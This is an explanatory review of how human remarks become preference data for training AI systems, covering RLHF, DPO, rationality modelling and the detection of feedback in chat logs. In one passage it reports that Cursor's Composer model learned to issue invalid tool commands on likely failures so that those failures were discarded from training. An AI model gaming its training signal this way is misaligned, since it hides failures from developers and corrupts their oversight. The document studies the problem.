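# Which human feedback should count as preference data when training AI systems

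## How a human remark becomes a training signal

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a large neural network to continue text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of treating the person who uses it. They then adjust its behaviour with feedback, meaning anything a person says or does in response to the system that could be used to train it, including ratings, corrections, orders, praise and complaints. This later stage is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents RLHF as a way to avoid writing a reward function by hand. A reward function is a rule that assigns each behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better behaviour, and it would be hard to write one for "a good email".

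People react to an assistant for many reasons, and only some of their reactions express a preference, which is a ranking of one outcome or behaviour above another. If developers train on the other reactions as though they were preferences, the assistant drifts towards behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Five remarks about one email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write to a client and propose a meeting. The assistant produces four friendly paragraphs suggesting a meeting at the client's office in Tokyo. The user then says one of five things:

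- "Too long"
- "Make it formal"
- "The client is in Osaka, not Tokyo"
- "What's the weather there?"
- "Great"

Each of these is a remark, meaning a single utterance or reaction that no one has yet classified as feedback or not. With "Too long", the user criticizes the draft and says what is wrong with it. "Make it formal" is an instruction to change the draft, but the user may not think the draft was a poor answer to the original request, which never mentioned tone. The Osaka remark adds a fact that the assistant may have had no way of knowing. The weather question starts a new task. "Great" seems to express approval.

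A training system might classify every remark as approval or disapproval and make drafts like this one more or less likely accordingly. Treating "Too long" as disapproval is roughly right, although it also penalizes the friendly tone and the proposed meeting. If "Make it formal" also counts as disapproval, the assistant becomes less friendly in emails to people's friends. The Osaka remark lowers the score of a draft with one wrong word, and the assistant could plausibly learn to leave out place names. No score is correct for the weather question, because the user may have sent the draft or given up on it.

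There is some evidence that even a remark like "Great" can be an unsafe training signal. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small language models on simulated shopping and customer-service tasks and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read the request and the user's reaction, but never the result. It mistook users politely giving up for success, and three of the five shopping runs that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and attempts without one were not used for training. Four of its five runs stayed close to runs trained on the true outcome for two weeks, then declined because clean examples were scarce. On the customer-service tasks, the simulated customer could not see whether the job had been done, and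 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Five runs is a small number and the users were simulated, but real people also thank helpers who have failed, so the problem seems likely to carry over.

### Preference, instruction, evidence

A learner can read a remark as a preference, an instruction or evidence. Under the preference reading, the user is ranking one behaviour above another, and the learner makes the higher-ranked behaviour more likely. Under the instruction reading, the user is telling the assistant what to do, and the assistant does it, whatever the user's reasons. Under the evidence reading, the learner updates its beliefs about what the user wants or about the world, then uses them to decide what to do.

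"Too long" fits fairly well as a preference, since the person would presumably rank a shorter version of the email above this one. "Make it formal" is an instruction. The Osaka remark is evidence about the world and doesn't directly provide a ranking of behaviours. The weather question is a request for something else and has almost no bearing on the email. "Great" suggests a preference but doesn't specify what the draft is better than.

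One remark can be read in more than one way, and the choice of reading mainly affects what happens later. Suppose the user who said "Make it formal" asks for an email to a colleague next week. If the assistant treated the remark only as an instruction, the new email is unaffected. If the developers stored the formal rewrite as preferred to the friendly draft, training pushes all emails towards formality, including the one to the colleague. If the learner treated the remark as evidence, the effect depends on the reason it inferred for the request. A formal house style at the firm would be relevant to the colleague's email, but the importance of that particular client would not.

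Kaufmann and colleagues sort feedback by the intent behind it. Explicit feedback can be evaluative, instructive or descriptive. They call implicit feedback "literal", meaning that the person acts for their own purposes, for instance by hitting a robot's stop button, and reveals a preference in doing so. These categories match the three readings only loosely, because a learner can interpret a remark differently from how the speaker intended it, for example by treating an order as evidence.

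### From two answers to a trained model

The standard training route uses only the preference reading. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. First, developers fine-tune the pretrained network on good example answers. Second, they draw two answers to the same prompt from that network, and a rater, a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs, picks one. They use many such picks to train a reward model, a second network that estimates the reward function. Third, they train the policy, the assistant's rule for choosing what to say in each situation. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

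To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose A is a one-paragraph version of the client email with a reward of 2, and B is the four-paragraph draft with a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. About 27 raters in 100 would pick the long draft. The formula treats their choices as chance variation around one shared ranking, even if those raters like long emails. It also uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both would leave the probability unchanged, so a reward of 2 doesn't mean that an answer is good in absolute terms.

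Training uses the same formula to find scores that fit the raters' recorded choices. The reward model scores both answers, and the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the short email and 1.31 if the rater chose the long one. Developers adjust the network to minimize the total penalty. If 73 raters in 100 choose the short email, the gap between the two scores settles near 1.

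A reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was trained on, so in the last phase developers discourage the policy from moving far from the starting network. They have it maximise the average reward minus λ times its divergence from that network. The divergence measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing the same few high-scoring answers over and over. In the general form that Kaufmann and colleagues give, the phases make a loop in which the updated policy produces new behaviour, people judge it, and developers update the reward model again.

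Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known result that, for any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against divergence gives each answer its probability under the starting network, multiplied by exp(r/λ) and divided by a constant for that prompt. Solved for r, this makes the reward of an answer equal to λ times the logarithm of (probability under the policy / probability under the starting network), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore replace r(A) and r(B) in the formula with the log ratios and fit the policy directly to the raters' picks. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight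 on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement learning route on summarization and single-turn dialogue, and it requires much less engineering. It uses the same data and the same assumption about how people choose, so it doesn't correct for remarks misread as preferences.

### Assumptions behind the standard route

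Every record of the form "for this prompt, A over B" depends on four assumptions: the person has a preference, their response expresses it, the preference concerns the behaviour shown, and it holds beyond this occasion.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the first two assumptions and argues that they hold to varying degrees. They are reasonable when raters agree on what they are judging, already have a stable view of it, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. Choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meet these conditions. Questions about harm or political neutrality are harder, and some raters answer them without having an opinion.

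Even a rater with a firm view may be unable to express it. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that comparison tasks mostly offered no way to reject both answers, so the winner may be bad. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, similarly notes that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown but may still be wrong. Strength of preference is also lost. Anthropic's early interface let raters mark their choice on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced it to a binary choice to train the reward model, so a rater who barely cared counted as much as one who cared a great deal.

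The third assumption is fairly safe in a comparison task, where the question is about the two answers on the screen. A spontaneous remark may be about something else, as when a user reads a draft and then asks, "What's the weather there?" Even in a comparison, the choice applies only to whole answers. When someone picks a short formal email over a long friendly one, we can't tell from the choice whether length or tone decided it.

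The fourth assumption is that each choice applies to other prompts and other people, since a reward model generalizes it to both. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is useful for answering that user but misleading as a guide to what other people want from a pasta recipe. They had a language model screen corrections and complaints from real conversations, and it judged that 47.9% of them should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these judgments and marked 86.1% as correct. If the 47.9% figure is roughly right, developers who train a general assistant on all such feedback apply about half of it too widely.

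The theorem that justifies representing a person's preferences by a single number requires those preferences to be complete and consistent. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that RLHF meets essentially none of the theorem's conditions, because preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions. Lambert may well be right about the theory, but RLHF has still produced capable assistants. The most likely explanation is that the four assumptions hold often enough, in tasks that developers design with care, for errors to cancel out. There is much less reason to expect this of users' unprompted remarks.

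### Sources of feedback in 2026

Paid raters are still the source closest to the standard route. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and a small contract costs about $500,000, with data delivered weekly for about six weeks. AI models now supply some of the judgments, but the companies don't publish what share. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions experienced professionals who create examples of knowledge work.

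Users give feedback in an app when they choose between two answers, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or type their next message. Anthropic may train on chats that users report through the feedback buttons or otherwise allow it to use. OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless users opt out. Neither company's summary explains how it would interpret a remark such as "Make it formal" in those chats. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes one published method, which trains models directly on users' follow-up messages.

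*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the developers of the coding tool Cursor convert users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. At first the developers discarded any record in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward until the developers began to count such commands as failures. Learning nothing from unclear cases is therefore safe only as long as the model can't cause its own failures to be discarded.

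People often give robots feedback by taking over the controls or speaking up. *ESI* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, describes several systems that learn from such feedback. Sirius imitates both its own runs and human interventions, weighting them differently, and Yell At Your Robot uses spoken corrections to improve the part of the policy that makes high-level decisions. *BEE* (2026) instead treats corrections as evidence. It trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be along each dimension. If people always lower the gripper by the same amount but shift it sideways by varying amounts, the policy follows their corrections closely on height and has more freedom sideways.

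Written comments carry the most information, and developers differ in how much of it they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders the methods by how much they compress the comment. At one end, developers train on the full critique and the revised answer, which risks teaching the model to follow mistaken critiques too. At the other end, they reduce the comment to a single number, so "Too long" becomes a negative score. Lambert notes that written critiques are harder to collect and are rarely used extensively in practice.

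The text of a user's complaint seems worth keeping. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve answers that real users had complained about, with and without the complaint. A small model fixed the problem in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it, and a larger model did so in 89% and 70%. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human annotators' on these real conversations, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Agreement was high on answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors, and on those the small model's rate rose from 42.7% without the complaint to 77.9% with it.

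## Treating all feedback as evidence about what a person wants

The standard method learns from choices between two answers. People also rewrite drafts, push robot arms and press stop buttons, but a system built only for comparisons can't learn from these actions. A system that treats all feedback as evidence about what a person wants can. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a general way to do this, which is to treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, then infer what the person would have to want for that choice to make sense.

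### Feedback as a choice among options

The recipe starts with the option set, which contains everything the person could have done at that moment, including nothing. A grounding function then maps each option to some behaviour of the AI. This step is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, and a button press or a sentence has no score of its own. Finally, the learner needs a feedback model, an assumption about how likely a person is to give each piece of feedback, given what they want. Jeon and colleagues make the chance of a choice rise exponentially with its reward:

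P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options)

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c maps to. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a person's choices follow their preferences. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

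| Feedback | Option set | Behaviour each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have demonstrated | That behaviour |
| Correction (pushing a robot's arm) | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button or do nothing | Press: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the whole planned path |

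Under this approach, a robot treats a press of its off switch as a comparison as well as a command to stop. The person could have let it carry on, so the press indicates that they preferred the robot to stand still rather than finish its plan. The robot can then avoid similar plans in future, even when nobody is near the button.

Praise works in a similar way. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a machine according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. On this reading, the user who says "Great" about an email is ranking it above the draft they expected, even though the remark mentions no other draft.

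Language can also be treated as evidence about what a person wants, although evaluations, instructions and descriptions each need their own options and grounding. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay put would probably have said so, and a learner that includes "Stay there" among the options can account for this. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that a small adjustment wouldn't have been enough.

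The weak point of this approach is that the learner usually has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Suppose a user edits email drafts on a phone and only deletes sentences, because typing is a nuisance. A learner that counts every possible email as an option will conclude that the user had nothing to add. The set of options can also be too large to compute with. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) raises this problem for demonstrations, where the options may be infinite. A common workaround is to treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each action.

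### One update, worked through

Suppose a user picks a short email over a long one. The learner has two hypotheses, that the short email is better by 1 and that it is worse by 1, and assigns each a probability of 0.5.

With β = 2, a user who prefers the short email picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. A user who prefers the long one picks the short one by mistake with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to sum to 1:

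0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

With β = 0.5, the two figures are 0.62 and 0.38, so the learner is only 62% confident that the user prefers the short email. Each choice of the short email multiplies the odds that the user prefers it by exp(β), so four choices at β = 0.5 count as much as one at β = 2.

The value of β depends partly on the scale of the rewards. If developers double β and halve every reward, the probabilities stay the same, so with a single source of feedback they can often set β to 1 and learn the rewards on that scale. This stops working when some feedback is more reliable than the rest. If users choose carefully between finished drafts but edit carelessly, one shared value of β gives the edits too much weight or the choices too little.

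### What happens when beta is wrong

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this on simulated people who used demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops to guide a learner around a grid of coloured cells. One learner assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback. Another first estimated β for each type from feedback on tasks where it already knew the reward function. When the feedback was very noisy, the learner that estimated β lost much less reward than the one that assumed β = 1, and it did nearly as well as one that had the true value.

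Guessing β too high did more damage than guessing it too low. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function explains their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. But the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the email example, if the user picked the short draft by accident, the learner still gives the true reward function a probability of 0.38 at β = 0.5, but only 0.12 at β = 2. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side.

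A low guess for β also causes problems when the learner chooses which questions to ask. In one test, comparisons were far more reliable than the default β implied and demonstrations were far less reliable, so using the default led the learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β still helped with short-sighted people and with people who attend mostly to the most intense moments, but not with people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. A study with seven real users gave similar results to the main simulations. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls, and made little difference to comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway. The sample was very small, and the method requires participants to pretend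 to want something specified in advance.

Reliability can also vary from one choice to the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β separately for each comparison. They used questions that tend to trigger known biases. In one, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and most judge it likelier that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That judgment must be wrong, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model judged how likely each recorded choice was to reflect such a bias, and the researchers set β lower for choices that were more likely to be biased.

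In a simulation, raters favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Training a model on these choices with β fixed at 1 reduced its rate of correct answers from 42.4% to 1.8%, because with a fixed β the model learns to rank answers as most raters do, even when they are wrong. When β was set for each choice, the trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time.

The gain came from the judge, since the learner could not have inferred from the choices alone that the majority was wrong. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the improvement over the fixed-β model exceeded 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected at close to chance, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers also needed some examples with known correct answers to calibrate the judge and tune the method.

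### Mixing kinds of feedback

In principle, a learner can easily combine different types of feedback. For each candidate reward function, it multiplies the probabilities of everything the person did, using a separate β for each type. This assumes that, given the reward function, one reaction doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful for a user who complains twice and then gives up.

Different types of feedback also give the learner different information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) measured how many reward functions remained possible after each type of feedback, assuming people were perfectly reliable. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one is treated as better than many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, since they can rank any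 two behaviours. However, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were very error-prone, so it seems sensible to begin with demonstrations only if people can give them well.

The broadest test of mixing feedback types gave uneven results. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that score groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained a separate reward model on each type. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no special advantage, and the two descriptive types generally did best.

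Metz and colleagues then combined the six reward models, either by averaging their scores or by giving more weight to the models with lower uncertainty. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the combination matched the best single type of feedback and clearly beat the average one, so it protected against picking a poor type. It gave no such protection in Walker2d, a walking task, where it did no better than the average single type and sometimes worse. In early experiments, combining a well-chosen subset of types worked better than combining all six.

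The method of combination may be part of the trouble. Averaging finished reward models differs from multiplying probabilities, and two models may use different scales. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, criticizes after-the-fact combination on these grounds. Its method fits a single reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, with a separate feedback model for each. The chance of a stop, for example, rises as the robot's mistakes accumulate, so a stop can count against everything that led up to it. In the paper's benchmarks, learning from the feedback types jointly beat learning from any one of them.

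All these results on mixing come from simulated feedback, which researchers generate from a reward function they already know. They show that the mathematics can work when the feedback model is roughly right, but not how often the model is right about real people. Good performance also doesn't prove that the learner has found the right reward function. In one task, Metz and colleagues trained agents to near-expert level with reward models whose scores correlated only weakly with the true reward.

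### Why behaviour alone is not enough

So far, the learner has had outside help distinguishing a person's wants from their mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues told people what to want while estimating β, and Horter and colleagues used a judge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the learner needs some help of this kind.

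"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, even if it does so by ignoring the reward function. More observation can't show which reward function is the person's, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some possible reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

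Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that it doesn't help here. Take a user who always picks the shorter of two emails. Three very simple explanations fit:

- The user wants nothing in particular and picks the shorter email regardless.
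- The user wants to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and succeeds.
- The user wants to avoid exactly what they are doing, and always fails.

Each of the three explanations needs a program hardly longer than a plain record of the behaviour, so all three are among the simplest available in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated, because it has to specify all of a person's biases in detail.

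A further result, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that every explanation of a person's behavior has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and errs in the opposite direction. This is because exp(β × r), in the formula for reward-rational choice, stays the same if β and r both change sign. A user who likes short emails and chooses well is therefore indistinguishable from one who likes long emails and reliably chooses badly. Developers exclude the second user by assuming that β is positive, which is an excellent assumption but doesn't come from the data.

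### Shared assumptions about people

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions.

Armstrong's post *Figuring out what Alice wants* illustrates the idea with a poker game. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. In practice, we could find out by watching how she responds when he flirts with her or listening to what she tells her friends. But this works only because we assume that Alice shows love and confides in friends roughly as other people do. An agent could love Bob and still behave in every situation like someone who wants money, though it wouldn't be recognizably human. Armstrong therefore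 calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Designers can extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the learner.

A commenter on the post objected that this doesn't solve the problem, because the learner would have to infer people's assumptions from their behavior, and the proof applies to that inference too. Armstrong agreed that extracting assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but argued that both are possible if researchers look inside the mind. Two programs can produce the same outputs by different internal steps, and we may reasonably credit them with different preferences. For people, the relevant steps would be the moments when someone imagines a situation and labels it better or worse. The commenter replied that neuroscience is far from reading such labels, and that someone would still have to decide which ones express the person's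 own values. For instance, when you imagine what a friend wants, your brain also contains the friend's likes and dislikes.

The objection seems logically right, but it is less damaging in practice because designers don't have to derive the assumptions from nothing. Language models learn much of what people believe about each other's mistakes from text, which is presumably why an off-the-shelf model recognized most of the biases in the experiment by Horter and colleagues. The difficulty remains where people disagree about what a mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments differ between cultures, and that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In those cases, whoever chooses the judge also chooses whose view of rationality the AI learns. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated choices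 risks paternalism.

### Modelling what the evaluator believed

A common reason feedback is mistaken is that the person is wrong about what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The learning algorithm treated this as approval of hovering. Lang and Forré propose interpreting the approval as a response to what the evaluators believed they saw, which was a grasp.

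In one model of human feedback, a person cares about certain features of behaviour and attaches a value to each. The person's feedback is the sum of those values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. The true worth of the behaviour is the same sum, calculated from the features actually present. A learner that knows the person's beliefs can work out the values from the feedback, then use them to evaluate what the behaviour was really like.

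Suppose the only features are "near the ball" and "grasping it". In the first video, the hand is only near the ball, but an evaluator believes it is also grasping it and gives a score of 1. Either feature could explain that score. In a second video, the evaluator sees a hand that is near the ball but clearly not grasping it, and gives a score of 0. Nearness is therefore worth 0 and grasping is worth 1, so the first video's true score is 0, even though the evaluator approved of it.

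The ambiguity would have remained without the second video. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the learner can use a more flexible belief model in place of the true one, if it can represent every pairing of values and feedback that the true one allows and the evaluator's beliefs still vary enough under it. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

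The approach would suit the simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiments, who thanked the assistant for jobs it had not done. The learner would treat their thanks as evidence that they wanted the job they believed was finished. But to do this, the learner needs a model of what the evaluator believes, and the feedback alone may not supply one. Approval of a robot hand that hovers without grasping is equally consistent with an evaluator who wants a grasp and mistakenly thinks it happened and one who sees accurately and likes hovering. Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows everything about how the evaluator forms judgments except the evaluator's values. A belief model is thus another normative assumption, though a relatively safe one, since designers can often check what an evaluator was able to see.

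### Feedback that stays open to reinterpretation

Both the judge and the belief model interpret feedback by a method the designers chose in advance. If that method is wrong, more feedback may only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that no feedback should be final and that every method of interpretation should be open to correction. The learner should be able to reinterpret old feedback in light of new feedback, and also to revise how it does this.

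Demski uses language learning as a model. Children hear many slips and unfinished sentences, and nobody can state all the rules of correct usage for them. They still learn to tell correct speech from mistakes, and sometimes they come to speak better than their teachers.

Reinterpreting feedback involves more than becoming less sure of it. A low β makes the learner less sure that "Too long" reflects a real preference, but doesn't change how the learner interprets the remark. Suppose the learner thinks it 80% likely that a user who says this means the whole email and 20% likely that they mean the sentences. The user then praises a long email made up of short sentences. If such praise has a probability of 0.1 under the first reading and 0.6 under the second, Bayes' rule gives 0.08 against 0.12, so the sentence reading is now 60% likely. The learner's interpretation of all the user's earlier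 complaints changes too. This would be impossible if the system had already converted each complaint into a low score for a long email and discarded the words.

Ordinary Bayesian methods can handle that example because the designers listed both readings beforehand. Demski also wants to leave open the list itself and the rules for revising it. This could create an endless series of levels, since the learner would have to learn what people want, how to learn that, how to learn how to learn it, and so on. Demski proposes letting lessons carry over between levels, so that one learner can accept comments on any of them, including on how it reasons.

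Demski sketched a design in which one process repeatedly selects its own goals and degree of caution, but judged that it fell short of the aim. The step that turned feedback into an update was fixed forever, so the feedback still could not be reinterpreted.

Even a successful design would still face Armstrong and Mindermann's limit, because their proof covers everything a person would ever do, including anything they would say about how to interpret them. Suppose the user explains, "When I say too long, I mean the sentences." This is more behaviour to interpret, and it helps only if the learner already assumes that people who explain themselves are usually trying to be understood. Otherwise, the learner cannot rule out that the person wants the opposite and misdescribes their wishes at every level. Demski accepts that a preference for simplicity is not enough and that the learner needs other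 information to start from.

The proposal therefore moves the limit up a level, but it still helps. The designers no longer have to be right about what "Too long" means, as they would with a fixed method of interpretation, provided the learner understands corrections well enough to fix their mistakes. The starting assumptions only have to be good enough to learn from, though nobody has worked out how good that is. It is also doubtful that people can give useful feedback several levels up, where they easily overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case.

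Developers can most easily apply this idea by storing each original remark and its context along with the score derived from it. Letting a deployed system reinterpret the feedback is riskier. A system that can reinterpret an old complaint can also dismiss a new objection as a mistake, and the people objecting may have no way to override that interpretation.

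## Finding the remarks that respond to the AI's behaviour

A company that stores its chats has millions of messages, but in most of them the user is making a new request, such as asking about the weather after reading a draft email. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *WildReward* that about 82% of follow-up messages in one large public collection carry no explicit feedback. Most researchers use a language model as a classifier to pick out the messages that react to the assistant's last answer. A newer method skips the classifier and has the model being trained estimate how much each message matters.

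### Five kinds of conversational feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) defines categories of feedback that several later papers build on. Part of a message counts as feedback if it refers to the assistant's last answer and a reader can tell this from the words alone. This excludes silent reactions, such as moving on to the next question in annoyance. One of the researchers labelled 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. The examples below apply the categories to the email that proposed a meeting in Tokyo.

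| Category | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I wanted an email that proposes a meeting" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure that's the right office?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "The client is in Osaka, not Tokyo" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great" | 9 |

These distinctions are useful because developers can use each kind of remark differently. A correction shows what a better answer would contain, while "That's wrong" only marks the answer as a bad example. When a user rephrases a request, the assistant answers nearly the same question twice, and developers can record the second answer as preferred if they assume it is better than the first. A request for clarification is milder than the other complaints, since it usually means that the answer was broadly right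 but left something out.

"Make it formal" doesn't clearly fit any category in the table, because the user isn't repeating the request and hasn't called the draft wrong. An annotator can put the remark under rephrasing, which counts it as a complaint, or treat it as a new request, which discards whatever it reveals about the draft.

Choices like this strongly affect how common feedback appears to be. Three teams have counted it in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT models, with very different results. Peng and colleagues' estimate implies that about 18% of follow-up messages are explicit feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the messages, and their figures show that about 45% of follow-ups were either praise or another attempt at the same request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback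 in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and marked 165 of 179 follow-ups (92%) as feedback.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled long ones, and Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were renewed attempts containing some feedback. The rest probably comes from how the teams define feedback. A user who refines a request may be correcting a bad answer or just thinking of more things to ask for, and the teams distinguish these cases differently.

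### How well people and models detect it

People agree fairly well, though far from perfectly, on what counts as feedback. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a second annotator relabelled some of the LMSYS conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues got a kappa of 0.65 for whether a message contained feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they split feedback into positive and negative, and 0.60 for the full set of categories.

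Language models did much worse. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral, a description of the five categories and asked it to copy out any matching passages. It returned 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that the annotator had found. Some of the false alarms were debatable. One user told the assistant that they wanted to know how it worked, received a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classed this as a request for clarification, but the annotator classed it as a new question.

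The categories were essential. When the researchers removed them and asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693 passages and none of them matched. It often picked the user's opening request, which can't be a reaction to anything the AI did. Mixtral's confidence ratings didn't help either, because it gave over 96% of its findings the top score.

Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt, with worked examples, for the model GPT-4o-mini. On short excerpts, it correctly judged whether the last message was feedback 81% of the time, but on whole conversations its accuracy fell to 42%. In those conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback that the annotators had marked. A developer who used it would miss most of the feedback and still train on many messages that weren't feedback.

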